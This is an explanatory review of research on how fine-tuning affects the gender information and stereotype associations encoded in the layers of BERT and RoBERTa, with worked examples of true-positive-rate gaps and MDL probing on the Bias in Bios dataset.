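# How Fine-Tuning Changes the Gender Bias Encoded in Language Model Layers

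## Encoder models, fine-tuning and the meanings of gender bias

Encoder models are language models that turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can compare, search or sort. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. RoBERTa is a later model with much the same architecture. Encoders do not write replies as chatbots do, but much everyday software uses them. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) describes embedding models, which encode whole documents, as central to systems that match job candidates with vacancies.

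An encoder model such as BERT is usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to fill in missing words across a very large body of text, and it picks up patterns about gender, such as that "she" goes with "mother" and that "she" appears more often near "nurse" than near "surgeon". In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a particular task, such as predicting people's occupations from their biographies, which changes its weights. The question is how learning to predict occupations affects what BERT already encodes about gender.

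### From a text to a prediction

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token gets a starting vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) explain in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* that, in every layer, an attention mechanism computes a weight for each pair of tokens and builds each token's new vector as a weighted average over the text. A small neural network then processes the result. The vector that a layer computes for a token, or for a whole text, is called a representation. By the upper layers, the representation of "nurse" has mixed with those of "she", "ward" and other nearby words, so the gender content of a word's representation can differ from layer to layer.

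*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of the model. The smaller has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million weights, and the larger has 24 layers and 340 million weights. Both put an extra token, called CLS for "classification", in front of every text. This token doesn't correspond to any word, and its vector in the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text when a task needs one.

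Devlin and colleagues pretrained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of these, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. Nobody labelled the text for gender, but this training still rewards a model for encoding it. For example, a model will fill the gap in "The nurse said that ___ was tired" better if its representations carry over the gender mentioned earlier in the text or, where the text mentions none, reflect which pronoun usually follows "nurse".

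During pretraining, the CLS vector helped to predict whether one sentence followed another. Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. This matters for any before-and-after comparison, because fine-tuning gives the vector a new summarising role.

To fine-tune BERT to predict occupations, developers add a classification head, a small output layer that turns the final CLS vector into one probability per occupation. With 28 occupations and vectors of 768 numbers, the head needs 28 × 768 = 21,504 weights, compared with 110 million in the encoder. Standard training adjusts the weights in both the encoder and the head to reduce the error between the predicted probabilities and the true occupation. Developers can also freeze the encoder and train only the head, as Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) did in one of their experiments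 in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. The representations then cannot change, so any change in the predictions must come from the head.

### Three things called gender bias

Researchers use "gender bias" for at least three things that need separate names. The first is gender information, which is anything in a representation that can be used to predict the gender of the person described. The second is a stereotype association, which is a link between a gender and something that does not imply that gender, such as an occupation. The third is unequal prediction, which occurs when a classifier has a higher error rate for one gender than for the other.

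A model often needs gender information. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, distinguish factual gender, such as the tie between "woman" and "she", from stereotypical gender, such as the tie between "nurse" and "she". Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, point out that a system without factual gender could not identify the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, instead count a layer as biased if gender is markedly easier to extract from it than from the same layer of an untrained model. They argue that gender should play no part in predicting an occupation or retrieving a résumé, so a model that encodes it could misuse it. The worry is fair, but under this definition a model that merely registers the word "she" is biased, and a finding of "less bias" means only that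 gender has become harder to extract.

A model can encode gender information without associating an occupation with either gender or recognising men and women in that occupation at different rates. For example, a classifier might have to predict the occupation in "He works nights as a nurse on a surgical ward" with "as a nurse" deleted. The model's representation could encode "he" even if "nurse" leans toward neither gender and the classifier recognises male and female nurses equally often.

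Now suppose that the vector for "nurse" lies close to words for women, and would lie in exactly the same place if the sentence began with "She". The vector then reflects a stereotype but doesn't show whether this nurse is a man. If the classifier relies on "nights" and "ward", it may still treat both genders alike. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, found something similar in a BERT model that they trained from scratch on Dutch. The model did separate male from female words, but in short sentences such as the Dutch for "She is a plumber", the stereotype often outweighed the pronoun and the vector for the occupation stayed on the male side.

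Unequal predictions can arise without a stereotype. For example, a classifier may treat "surgical" as a sign of a surgeon, and male nurses may mention surgery more often than female nurses do. The classifier will then miss more of the male nurses, although nothing in the model ties nursing to women. But if male and female nurses get different results, those results reveal something about gender, so the representation must contain at least a trace of gender information. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) states this formally. If the texts of men and women in an occupation had the same distribution, a classifier would recognise both at the same rate. In principle, then, the other two meanings of gender bias are completely separable, while this one is only nearly so because it requires some gender information, which can be very faint.

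In trained models, factual gender information is hard to separate from gender stereotypes. Veloso and Schütze studied two models that continue texts, Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b, and found that the components involved in stereotyped answers largely overlap with those involved in factual ones. Switching off the neurons most relevant to stereotypes sharply reduced the models' ability to predict factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues built an editing method meant to remove stereotypes and preserve factual gender information. In Llama 2 7B, it reduced the regression slope for the influence of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she" from 0.234 to 0.128, but the slope for factual gender also fell, from 0.311 to 0.187. None of these models is an encoder, but the results make it unlikely that fine-tuning would change one kind of gender information without affecting the other.

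### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

Researchers call bias intrinsic when they measure it in a model's representations or word probabilities, apart from any task, and extrinsic when they measure it in the model's predictions on a task. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the two by where the bias resides. Leteno and colleagues distinguish them by where the bias originates, with intrinsic bias coming from pretraining and extrinsic bias from the fine-tuning data. The same bias can therefore be intrinsic in one usage and extrinsic in the other, since a stereotype from pretraining may well appear in a prediction.

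Extrinsic measures are more clearly connected to harm than intrinsic ones. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) note in *Choose Your Lenses* that women lose jobs if a CV filter picks out qualified men more often than qualified women, while the consequences are unclear if male names lie closer than female names to words about careers. Even so, about a third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures.

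*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether intrinsic measures, which assess bias in a model's representations, track bias in the systems built on them. The study raised and lowered the bias of word vectors, then trained systems on them to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. It found no reliable correlation across hundreds of models in English and Spanish. The vectors were of an older type, with one fixed vector per word, and stayed frozen while the systems trained. The result is therefore more a warning about intrinsic measures than a finding about fine-tuning, which changes the representations themselves.

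### Bias in Bios

Most of the studies relevant to fine-tuning use the Bias in Bios dataset, which De-Arteaga and colleagues built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, then kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The resulting dataset has 397,340 biographies in English, including 118,400 of professors and 1,406 of rappers. The median biography has 72 tokens. The classifier has to predict the person's occupation without the first sentence, which names it. For a made-up nurse called Nancy Lee, it would be given only the text saying that she graduated with honours and has experience in areas such as patient support and diabetes.

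Bias in Bios is popular because each biography is labelled with an occupation and a gender. The share of women in each occupation provides a ready definition of what is stereotypical, so Orgad and Belinkov list the dataset as compatible with an unusually wide range of intrinsic and extrinsic measures. Yadav, choosing among seven benchmarks in 2026, still found it the only one made of natural text resembling résumés. Using one dataset for both kinds of measure also has a technical advantage. Orgad and Belinkov found that how easily gender could be extracted from occupation models accounted for 57% of the variation in one extrinsic measure when both were measured on Bias in Bios, but only 2.5% when gender was extracted from a different set of sentences.

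De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns, so their labels are binary and leave out anyone whom neither "he" nor "she" fits. The biographies also differ by gender in more than pronouns. After scrubbing, which removes first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", a classifier the team trained on a gender-balanced sample still guessed gender correctly 68.2% of the time, against 50% by chance, partly from words such as "husband" and "women".

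### Measuring unequal predictions

The usual extrinsic measure on this dataset is the true positive rate (TPR) gap. The true positive rate for women in nursing is the share of female nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, and the gap subtracts the men's rate from the women's:

TPR gap (nurse) = P(predicted nurse | woman, nurse) − P(predicted nurse | man, nurse)

The gap covers only people who are nurses. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced a stricter standard, equalized odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of gender given the true label. For a yes-or-no label such as "nurse", this means both genders must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of people in other jobs whom the classifier labels as nurses. The equalized odds difference measures departures from this standard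 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is commonly reported as the larger of two absolute differences between the genders, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates.

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 900 | 100 |
| Nurses labelled "nurse" | 810 | 70 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| People in other occupations | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Of these, labelled "nurse" | 120 | 60 |
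| False positive rate | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The TPR gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 in favour of women. The false positive rates differ by 0.02, so the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the two gaps, is also 0.20. Men make up 10% of the nurses but only 70 of the 880 whom the classifier correctly identifies, about 8%. A recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of men than the profession has. The men's rate is based on just 100 people, so each additional man misclassified changes the gap by one percentage point. In the smaller occupations of Bias in Bios, the less common gender can easily have that few people.

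De-Arteaga and colleagues found gender bias in a classifier built without a pretrained language model. It used only a plain list of the words in each biography. The classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female ones. As a result, women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the data but 11.6% of those it identified. Biased predictions can therefore arise from the task data alone, although pretraining may add to the bias.

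Studies summarise the gaps for the 28 occupations in two ways. One is to add up their absolute values, so that a gap favouring women in nursing does not cancel one favouring men in surgery. This sum reflects how differently the classifier treats the genders. The other is to correlate the gaps with the share of women in each occupation, which reflects whether the differences follow existing imbalances. Either measure can be high while the other is near zero. Gaps of a tenth of a percentage point that track the share of women exactly give a correlation of 1 and a sum near zero, while large gaps scattered at random give a high sum and a correlation near zero. For a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the original data, Orgad and Belinkov report a sum of 2.35, which averages about 8 percentage points per occupation, and a correlation of 0.78, so the gaps were sizeable and mostly followed stereotypes.

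Both summaries are robust to changes in the test data. After Orgad and Belinkov reduced the test set to equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, the correlation was 0.75 and the sum was 2.38. The same correlation for precision, the share of people labelled "nurse" who are nurses, went from 0.71 to −0.89. Precision depends on how many women and men are in the test set, whereas a true positive rate is calculated for one gender in one occupation at a time.

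### Three positions

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar argue that fine-tuning dilutes gender information. After they trained encoders on Bias in Bios, gender was much harder to extract, especially from the last layers. Orgad and colleagues provide evidence for the opposing view, that fine-tuning strengthens gender associations. In models trained to resolve pronouns, the stereotypical gender of an occupation became easier to extract. Their work on occupations also suggests that fine-tuning can hide bias. Some models made fairer predictions after training on gender-balanced data, but became more biased again when the researchers retrained only the head on the original data.

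The dispute is partly about which parts of the model change, because a head of about 20,000 weights can alter the predictions while the layers beneath it keep what they already encoded. It is also about whether biased predictions come from the biographies used for fine-tuning or from stereotypes the model carried over from pretraining. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) call the second view the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*.

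## How gender is measured in each layer, and what pretrained encoders show

Researchers usually measure the gender information in a layer with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict gender from that layer's representations, and compare its score before and after fine-tuning. The encoder stays frozen while the probe trains, so the probe can use only the vectors that the encoder already computes. On Bias in Bios, the probe predicts from a biography's vector whether the person is a woman or a man. Training a separate probe for each layer shows how the score varies across the model.

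### Why accuracy misleads

A probe's high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the representations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrated this with random labels. The real task was to tag words with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, a slightly older language model than BERT. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe, which only weights and adds up the numbers in a vector, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. A gender probe could memorise in the same way, for instance by learning which first names belong to women.

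Probe accuracy also differs little between a trained model and a randomised one. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, then trained probes to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The probes were 92.9% accurate on the trained model's first layer and 90.7% accurate on the randomised one. Differences between layers can be smaller still. Probes for parts of speech were 97.48% accurate on the first layer and 97.31% on the second. When Voita and Titov retrained them from a different random start, the order reversed, with 97.38% on the first layer and 97.48% on the second.

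Biographies probably make this worse. The gender labels in Bias in Bios come from pronouns in the texts, so a probe should be right nearly every time on any layer that preserves a clear trace of "he" or "she". If every layer scores just below 100%, accuracy can't distinguish layers where gender is easy to extract from layers where extracting it takes a lot of training data.

### From accuracy to code length

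Voita and Titov's alternative, minimum description length (MDL) probing, accounts for both how well a probe predicts and how much it has to learn to do so. Voita (2020) explains in a blog post that the probe's goal changes from predicting labels to transmitting them. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations of 1,000 biographies, but only Alice has the gender labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the representations reveal gender clearly, Bob can nearly work out the labels without help, so Alice has to send very little.

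Without the representations, each binary label takes 1 bit to encode. With a probe, it takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. An undecided probe (p = 0.5) still needs 1 bit. The length falls to about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99, but rises to 6.6 bits when the probe is confidently wrong (p = 0.01).

Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, however, and sending its weights would cost bits too. The version of the method called online coding gets round this by letting both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive:

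1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. They divide the labels into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block at the full price of 1 bit per label.
3. Both train the probe on that block. They agreed on everything in advance, so they end up with identical probes.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block, at −log₂ p bits per label.
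5. Both retrain the probe on the first two blocks, Alice encodes the third, and so on to the end.

The transmission is hypothetical. Researchers only train the probes and add up the bits each block would take to send. Orgad and colleagues, for example, used a linear probe and ended the first block at 2% of the data, the second at 3% and the third at 4.4%. Each later block was larger than the one before.

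For n labels in K classes, with t₁ labels in the first block, the total is:

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | x)

The sum runs over all the labels after the first block. For each one, p(y | x) is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label y on the basis of the representation x, after training on the earlier blocks only. The comparison is with a uniform code, which treats every class as equally likely and ignores the representations:

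L(uniform) = n log₂ K

Compression = L(uniform) / L(online)

With two genders, log₂ K is 1, so the uniform code uses n bits. If the online code uses 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels out of 1,000 and an average of 0.05 bits for each of the other 900, its total length is 100 + 45 = 145 bits. Compression is then 1,000 / 145, or about 6.9.

In a layer where gender is harder to find, the first 100 labels might again take 1 bit each, the next 400 an average of 0.5 bits while the probe is still learning, and the last 500 just 0.05 bits each. The total is 100 + 200 + 25 = 325 bits, and compression is about 3.1. By the end, the two probes predict equally well, so their final accuracy could be identical. Compression is lower for the second layer because its probe needed five times as many labels to reach that level.

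This makes the score more robust than accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe in Voita and Titov's experiments was more accurate on random part-of-speech tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code was much longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

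### Reading a compression score

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, whose work provides the main layer-by-layer evidence, define the ratio as online length over uniform length, but their values only make sense if it is inverted. They report scores of about 23 for the last layer of BERT and treat higher scores as more gender information. Under the printed definition, a score of 23 would mean that each label took 23 bits to encode with the help of the representations, against 1 bit without. Voita and Titov's figures confirm that the ratio should be uniform length over online length. They report a compression of 4.0 for a task with 207,830 binary labels and an online code of 51 kilobits.

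Compression also exaggerates differences at the top of its range. Its inverse is the average number of bits needed to encode a label, so a fall in compression from 23 to 20 adds less than 0.01 bits per label, while a fall from 5 to 3 adds 0.13. The size of the first block also limits the maximum compression. In the worked example, compression could not exceed 10 because the first 100 labels always take 100 bits. With a first block of 2% of the labels, as in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, the maximum is 50.

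Compression scores from different datasets are not comparable. Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 10.12 for pretrained RoBERTa on biographies, but only 0.96 on WinoBias, a set of test sentences about people in stereotyped occupations. A score below 1 means that the probe's mistakes made the code for the labels longer than it would have been without a probe. The biographies test measured gender information, because the probe predicted a person's gender from a text that usually states it. The WinoBias test measured stereotype associations. Its probe predicted the stereotypical gender of an occupation from the occupation's vector, with the pronouns masked, and had to do so for occupations it had not seen in training.

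Even on one kind of data, MDL's ranking of two representations can reverse as the dataset grows, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. In their example, one representation is a copy of the label with some errors. A probe learns to use it immediately, but the errors limit the probe's accuracy. The other representation contains the exact label in a complicated form, which a probe can use only after seeing many examples. MDL therefore favors the flawed copy when the dataset is small and the exact label when it is large.

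An untrained RoBERTa, probed on the same biographies as a random baseline, reached a compression of 5.61. Random weights scramble a text without deleting it, so a biography with "she" in it still gets a systematically different vector from one with "he". Pretrained RoBERTa's compression of 10.12 is therefore more informative when compared with 5.61 than with 1.

### Gender directions and association tests

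Some researchers look for gender in the geometry of the vectors instead. One method is to subtract the vector for "he" from that for "she", "man" from "woman" and so on, then find the direction these differences share. Another is to train a linear classifier to separate male from female words and use its weights as the direction. Researchers can then project any other word's vector onto the direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The sign of the total shows whether the word falls on the male or the female side.

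A linear classifier of this kind is also a probe. Researchers use its probe score to measure how well it recovers known genders, and they use projection to measure whether a word without a gender of its own, such as "plumber", leans male or female, which can reveal a stereotype association.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) also measures stereotype associations. It compares two sets of target words, such as words for careers and words for family life, with two sets of attribute words, such as male and female names. For each target word w, it starts from cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way:

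s(w) = average similarity of w to male names − average similarity of w to female names

Effect size = (average s for career words − average s for family words) / standard deviation of s over all target words

A positive effect size means career words lie closer to male names than family words do. WEAT was designed for models with one fixed vector per word. A later version for encoder models, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), repeats the calculation with vectors from many sentences and takes a weighted average of the effect sizes. Orgad and colleagues drew the vectors for each word from 10,000 Reddit comments. The career and family test was the only one that detected bias in pretrained RoBERTa, with an effect size of 0.49, just under the conventional threshold of 0.5 for a medium effect.

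CEAT and compression can easily give different results, because a model may encode the gender of "she" perfectly without placing career words nearer to male words. Orgad and colleagues add that a name such as "Sarah" also carries information about class and culture, so an association test may measure more than gender.

### What a probe cannot show

None of these measures shows that a model uses the gender information it encodes. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe is trained separately from the model, so a successful probe shows only that the representations correlate with the property. He describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' representations. An occupation classifier could likewise encode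 gender without relying on it.

Testing whether a model uses the information it encodes requires an intervention, in which researchers change the information and check whether the model's behaviour changes too. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports such an intervention on an English LSTM, an older type of language model that reads a text word by word. Manipulating the gender bias in the model's input vectors affected its bias on later tasks. This is evidence of a causal link in this model's input layer, but the finding doesn't necessarily hold for the upper layers of BERT. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still caution that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

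A low score doesn't prove that gender information is absent either. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message, which contains the enemy's plan even though nobody can read it. They also note that processing data can never add information about a label, so a layer can't contain more information about a person's gender than the input text. So when compression rises from one layer to the next, gender has become easier to extract. A single vector can still gain information, however. The CLS vector is the same for every biography when it enters the model, so it contains no information about gender until attention brings some in from the other tokens.

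### The layer profile before fine-tuning

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used MDL probing on each layer of four pretrained encoders: BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and JINA Embeddings, a newer model popular for retrieving documents. They probed all four on Bias in Bios and compared each layer with the same layer of a random baseline. ALBERT, a lighter variant of BERT, and a smaller JINA model gave similar results.

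Compression follows the same overall pattern in every model. It falls through the middle layers and drops clearly below the random baseline, usually near the end. It then rises steeply and peaks in the last layer, at 23.47 for BERT-base and 23.08 for BERT-large. At that peak, encoding a gender label takes about 0.04 bits on average, including the first block of labels, which is sent uncompressed. RoBERTa-base had lower scores than the BERT models.

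Their account of the early layers is inconsistent. They first write that BERT-base shows no compression of gender in its first layers, while BERT-large shows a lot from the first layer. Later they describe gender information as concentrated in the initial and final layers, and then as minimally compressible in the lower layers of all models. These statements can't all be true of BERT-large. Their general claim that models begin by reducing the gender signal is also hard to reconcile with BERT-base, which by their own description had no signal to reduce. The choice of vector may partly explain the inconsistency. A CLS vector would start with no gender information, while an average over all the tokens would include the pronouns from the start, but their description of the method mentions only the representations at each layer. The rise in the final layers is more certain, since every version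 of their account includes it.

Their claim that larger models store more gender information may hold for the early layers, but in the last layer BERT-base scored slightly higher than BERT-large.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret the profile as two phases, in which the early layers set gender aside in favour of general linguistic features and the later layers restore and amplify it. The training objective could explain the second phase more simply. Voita and Titov found that layers with random weights all gave the same code length, whereas trained layers differed. They argue that the objective determines how representations change from layer to layer. BERT predicts missing words from the vectors of its last layer, so having gender readily available there helps when the missing word is "he" or "she". This explanation fits JINA Embeddings less obviously, because that model is meant to represent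 whole documents.

The dip below the random baseline likely occurs because training fills the middle layers' vectors with other distinctions, such as grammar and topic, so a small probe needs more examples to find gender. An untrained layer has no such structure, so the effect of a pronoun may be easier to detect. The dip doesn't mean that the middle layers delete gender, because the later layers could not recover it if they did.

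Orgad and colleagues probed the CLS vector of RoBERTa's last layer and got a score of 10.12 for the pretrained model, against 5.61 for its random baseline. This independently supports the peak in the last layer. But in both studies the probe could succeed just by detecting pronouns, so the profile mostly tracks factual gender. Stereotype associations could still be strongest in a different layer.

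### Gender directions from layer to layer

Earlier work on single words found less variation between layers. Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, looked for one gender direction in each layer of BERT-base. They wrote two passages identical except for 11 gendered pairs, such as "queen" and "king", and subtracted the vectors of one from those of the other at every position. They took the direction along which these differences varied most as the layer's gender direction. To test it, they projected 999 other gendered words, such as "baroness" and "barman", onto it and checked how many fell on the correct side. The direction separated the words well in every layer.

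The directions in later layers were also similar to the one in the input vectors. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that BERT passes gender information up from the input and that later layers add few new gender features. This need not conflict with the dip that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found. "Baroness" is female by definition, and its vector can keep that property through every layer, while the vector for a whole biography combines gender with everything else in the text. Bhardwaj and colleagues could also have missed a similar dip because they measured accuracy and had no untrained BERT for comparison.

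Their experiments with gender-neutral words point to a male default. They trained classifiers to sort words into male and female using BERT's vectors, with equal numbers of each in the training data, and then tested them on neutral words such as "guest" and "owner". Depending on the layer, the classifiers labeled 80% to 87% of these words as male.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also went beyond probing. They trained small networks on frozen CLS vectors to rate how strongly a tweet expresses an emotion, then compared the ratings for matching sentences about women and men. For joy, a network trained on the last layer rated the male version higher in 291 of 385 comparisons, while one trained on the layer just below rated the female version higher in 310. After the team removed the gender direction from every layer, the split for the last layer was 197 to 177 in favour of the female version, so the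 networks must have been relying on that direction. Ratings of real tweets were almost as accurate as before. The reversal between neighbouring layers suggests that bias in one layer's vectors may not predict bias in the next, even when gender is easy to extract from both.

### Stereotypes in a Dutch BERT

Klein and colleagues used a gender direction to test a stereotype against an explicit statement of gender. They trained a Dutch BERT on 508 books, about 26 million words, and saved copies during training. From each copy, they took last-layer vectors for 60 pairs of gendered words and trained a linear classifier to separate male from female, testing it on words held out of its training. Accuracy started at chance and levelled off at just above 92% after about 20 passes through the books.

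Gender information was spread over many of the vector's 768 dimensions. A classifier given only the most informative dimension was about 77% accurate, but removing that dimension left the full classifier above 92%. *The Birth of Bias*, by contrast, found gender information stored very locally in the input vectors of the LSTM. The spread doesn't rule out a single gender direction, because a direction can combine small contributions from hundreds of dimensions.

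The team then projected occupations from 5,148 short sentences, such as the Dutch for "The woman is a director", onto the gender direction. They counted a result as correct if the occupation fell on the side that matched the person's gender. Accuracy was 82.55% when that gender fitted the occupation's stereotype and 43.71% when it didn't. If the projection depended only on the person's gender, the two accuracies would be equal.

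Dutch has a female form for many occupations, such as "verpleegster" (female nurse) beside the unmarked "verpleger". The table converts Klein and colleagues' accuracies into the share of occupation vectors that fell on the female side.

| Occupation | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male, unmarked form | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female, unmarked form | 60% | 60% |
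| Mostly male, female form | not used | 83% |
| Mostly female, female form | not used | 97% |

With the unmarked form, whether the sentence was about a man or a woman made almost no difference. The result depended on who usually does the job and whether the word had a female ending.

The model saw less than a hundredth as much text as the original BERT, and a better-trained one might make more use of the subject of the sentence. Dutch also uses the unmarked, historically male form for everyone, which pulls such words towards the male side in a way that English may not. The test covers only one direction in one layer, so the gender of the person could still be present in the occupation's vector along another direction, or in the vectors for "man" and "woman", where a probe trained on the whole sentence would find it.

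## The case that fine-tuning dilutes gender information

Pretraining pushes BERT to make "he" and "she" easy to tell apart in its last layer. Fine-tuning on occupations replaces this objective with one that depends on how well the final CLS vector separates nurses from surgeons and teachers from lawyers. Each update sharpens those distinctions, but nothing in the new objective preserves the features that separated "he" from "she". Gender should therefore become harder to extract, either because these features erode as the weights change or because they survive as a smaller part of a vector that mostly reflects occupation.

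This would also explain why debiasing a pretrained model often does little to make its predictions fairer after fine-tuning. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that fine-tuning reduces the gender information in the encoder anyway, so reducing it beforehand makes little difference.

The argument assumes that predicting occupations doesn't require gender, and *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) provides good evidence for this. The study computed CLS vectors for the biographies with a pretrained BERT, then deleted the one direction whose removal made gender hardest for linear classifiers to predict. Their accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.32% to 52.48%, no better than always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell only from 79.14% to 78.86%.

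Removing gender more thoroughly caused a larger drop in accuracy. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) trained a small network to strip gender from BERT's vectors until even a nonlinear probe did little better than chance. Occupation accuracy then fell from 80.9% to 55.8%, possibly because gender and occupation are so closely correlated in the biographies. But this version of the method did not take the occupation task into account, so it may also have removed much other information. The result for linear classifiers is more relevant because the classification head is usually linear.

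Fine-tuning may preserve gender information that the model doesn't need, because it can still help predict occupation. If most nurses in the data are women, for example, "she" is weak evidence for nursing. The training error also doesn't penalize encoding gender. A head for 28 occupations responds to at most 28 directions in the 768-dimensional CLS vector. Gender information in the other dimensions, of which there are at least 740, doesn't affect the predictions and so doesn't raise the error. The argument for dilution makes some loss plausible, but it doesn't show how much to expect.

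### The layer-by-layer experiment

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured how fine-tuning changes the gender information in BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned each model to predict the occupation of the person in each Bias in Bios biography, out of 28 options, using 5 passes through the training data and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They then ran MDL probes on every layer and compared the results with those from the same models before fine-tuning. They also compared them with results from models of the same architectures given the same occupation training from untrained weights, which had therefore learned only from the biographies.

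Compression fell substantially in all three models, most of all in the last layers, where the pretrained models had scored highest. In many cases, gender became harder to extract than from networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models therefore cannot simply contain the gender information that the task teaches plus a remnant from pretraining, because the total would then be higher. More likely, pretrained models learn the task better, and their vectors group more tightly by occupation, while a network trained from scratch still passes on crude traces of individual words, including pronouns.

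Zakizadeh and Pilehvar add that even the networks with untrained starting weights had lower compression after fine-tuning than "their pretrained counterparts". This could mean that occupation training lowered compression in these networks. Since they had no pretrained gender features to overwrite, that would be strong evidence that the task itself causes the dilution. But it could also mean only that these networks scored lower than the pretrained models, which is much less surprising.

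Gender became harder to extract after fine-tuning in three models, so the drop itself is convincing. One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning actively suppresses gender, but the drop doesn't show this. Gender would also become harder to extract if its traces stayed the same while differences between occupations grew.

The design also has two weaknesses. The study mentions no repeat runs, and it says the probing data was the whole dataset, which would include the biographies used for fine-tuning. A model fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so the vectors of those biographies may reflect occupation more strongly, and gender less, than those of new biographies.

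### RoBERTa before and after

Orgad and colleagues avoided both problems. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the same task ten times with different random seeds, each for 10 passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They probed the final CLS vectors of biographies held out from training. The table also gives their compression scores as bits per 1,000 gender labels.

| RoBERTa-base | Compression | Bits per 1,000 labels |
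|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.12 | 99 |
| Untrained weights, no fine-tuning | 5.61 | 178 |
| Fine-tuned on occupations | 4.12 | 243 |

After fine-tuning, the labels took 243 bits, about two and a half times as many as before and more than the 178 they took with an untrained network. The spread across the ten runs was ±1.24, equivalent to a range of 187 to 347 bits, all of it above the untrained network's figure. The loss of gender information therefore varies a lot from run to run. But 243 bits is far below the 1,000 that the labels would take without the representations, so a good deal of gender information remains.

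### What occupation reveals about gender

Some of what remains could in principle come from occupation itself. Fine-tuning makes occupation easy to extract, and a probe can use it to guess gender without any trace of a pronoun. Suppose a probing set contains equal numbers of biographies from two occupations, one 90% female and the other 15% female, and the vectors reveal the occupation but nothing else. In an occupation where a share p of the people are women, the best possible code needs H(p) bits per gender label:

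H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(0.90) ≈ 0.469

H(0.15) ≈ 0.610

Average ≈ 0.539

Compression ≈ 1 / 0.539 ≈ 1.85

A probe that always guessed the more common gender in the occupation would be right 87.5% of the time. The gender shares here are extreme, and the effect shrinks as occupations become more evenly mixed. Still, a compression score of 1.85 or an accuracy of 87.5% could look like clear evidence that the model encodes gender when it has encoded only occupation.

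Orgad and colleagues balanced the probing set so that each occupation had as many women as men, which means a probe can't predict gender from occupation. Occupation alone allows a compression of only 1, so the score of 4.12 must come from other cues, such as pronouns, names and differences in wording.

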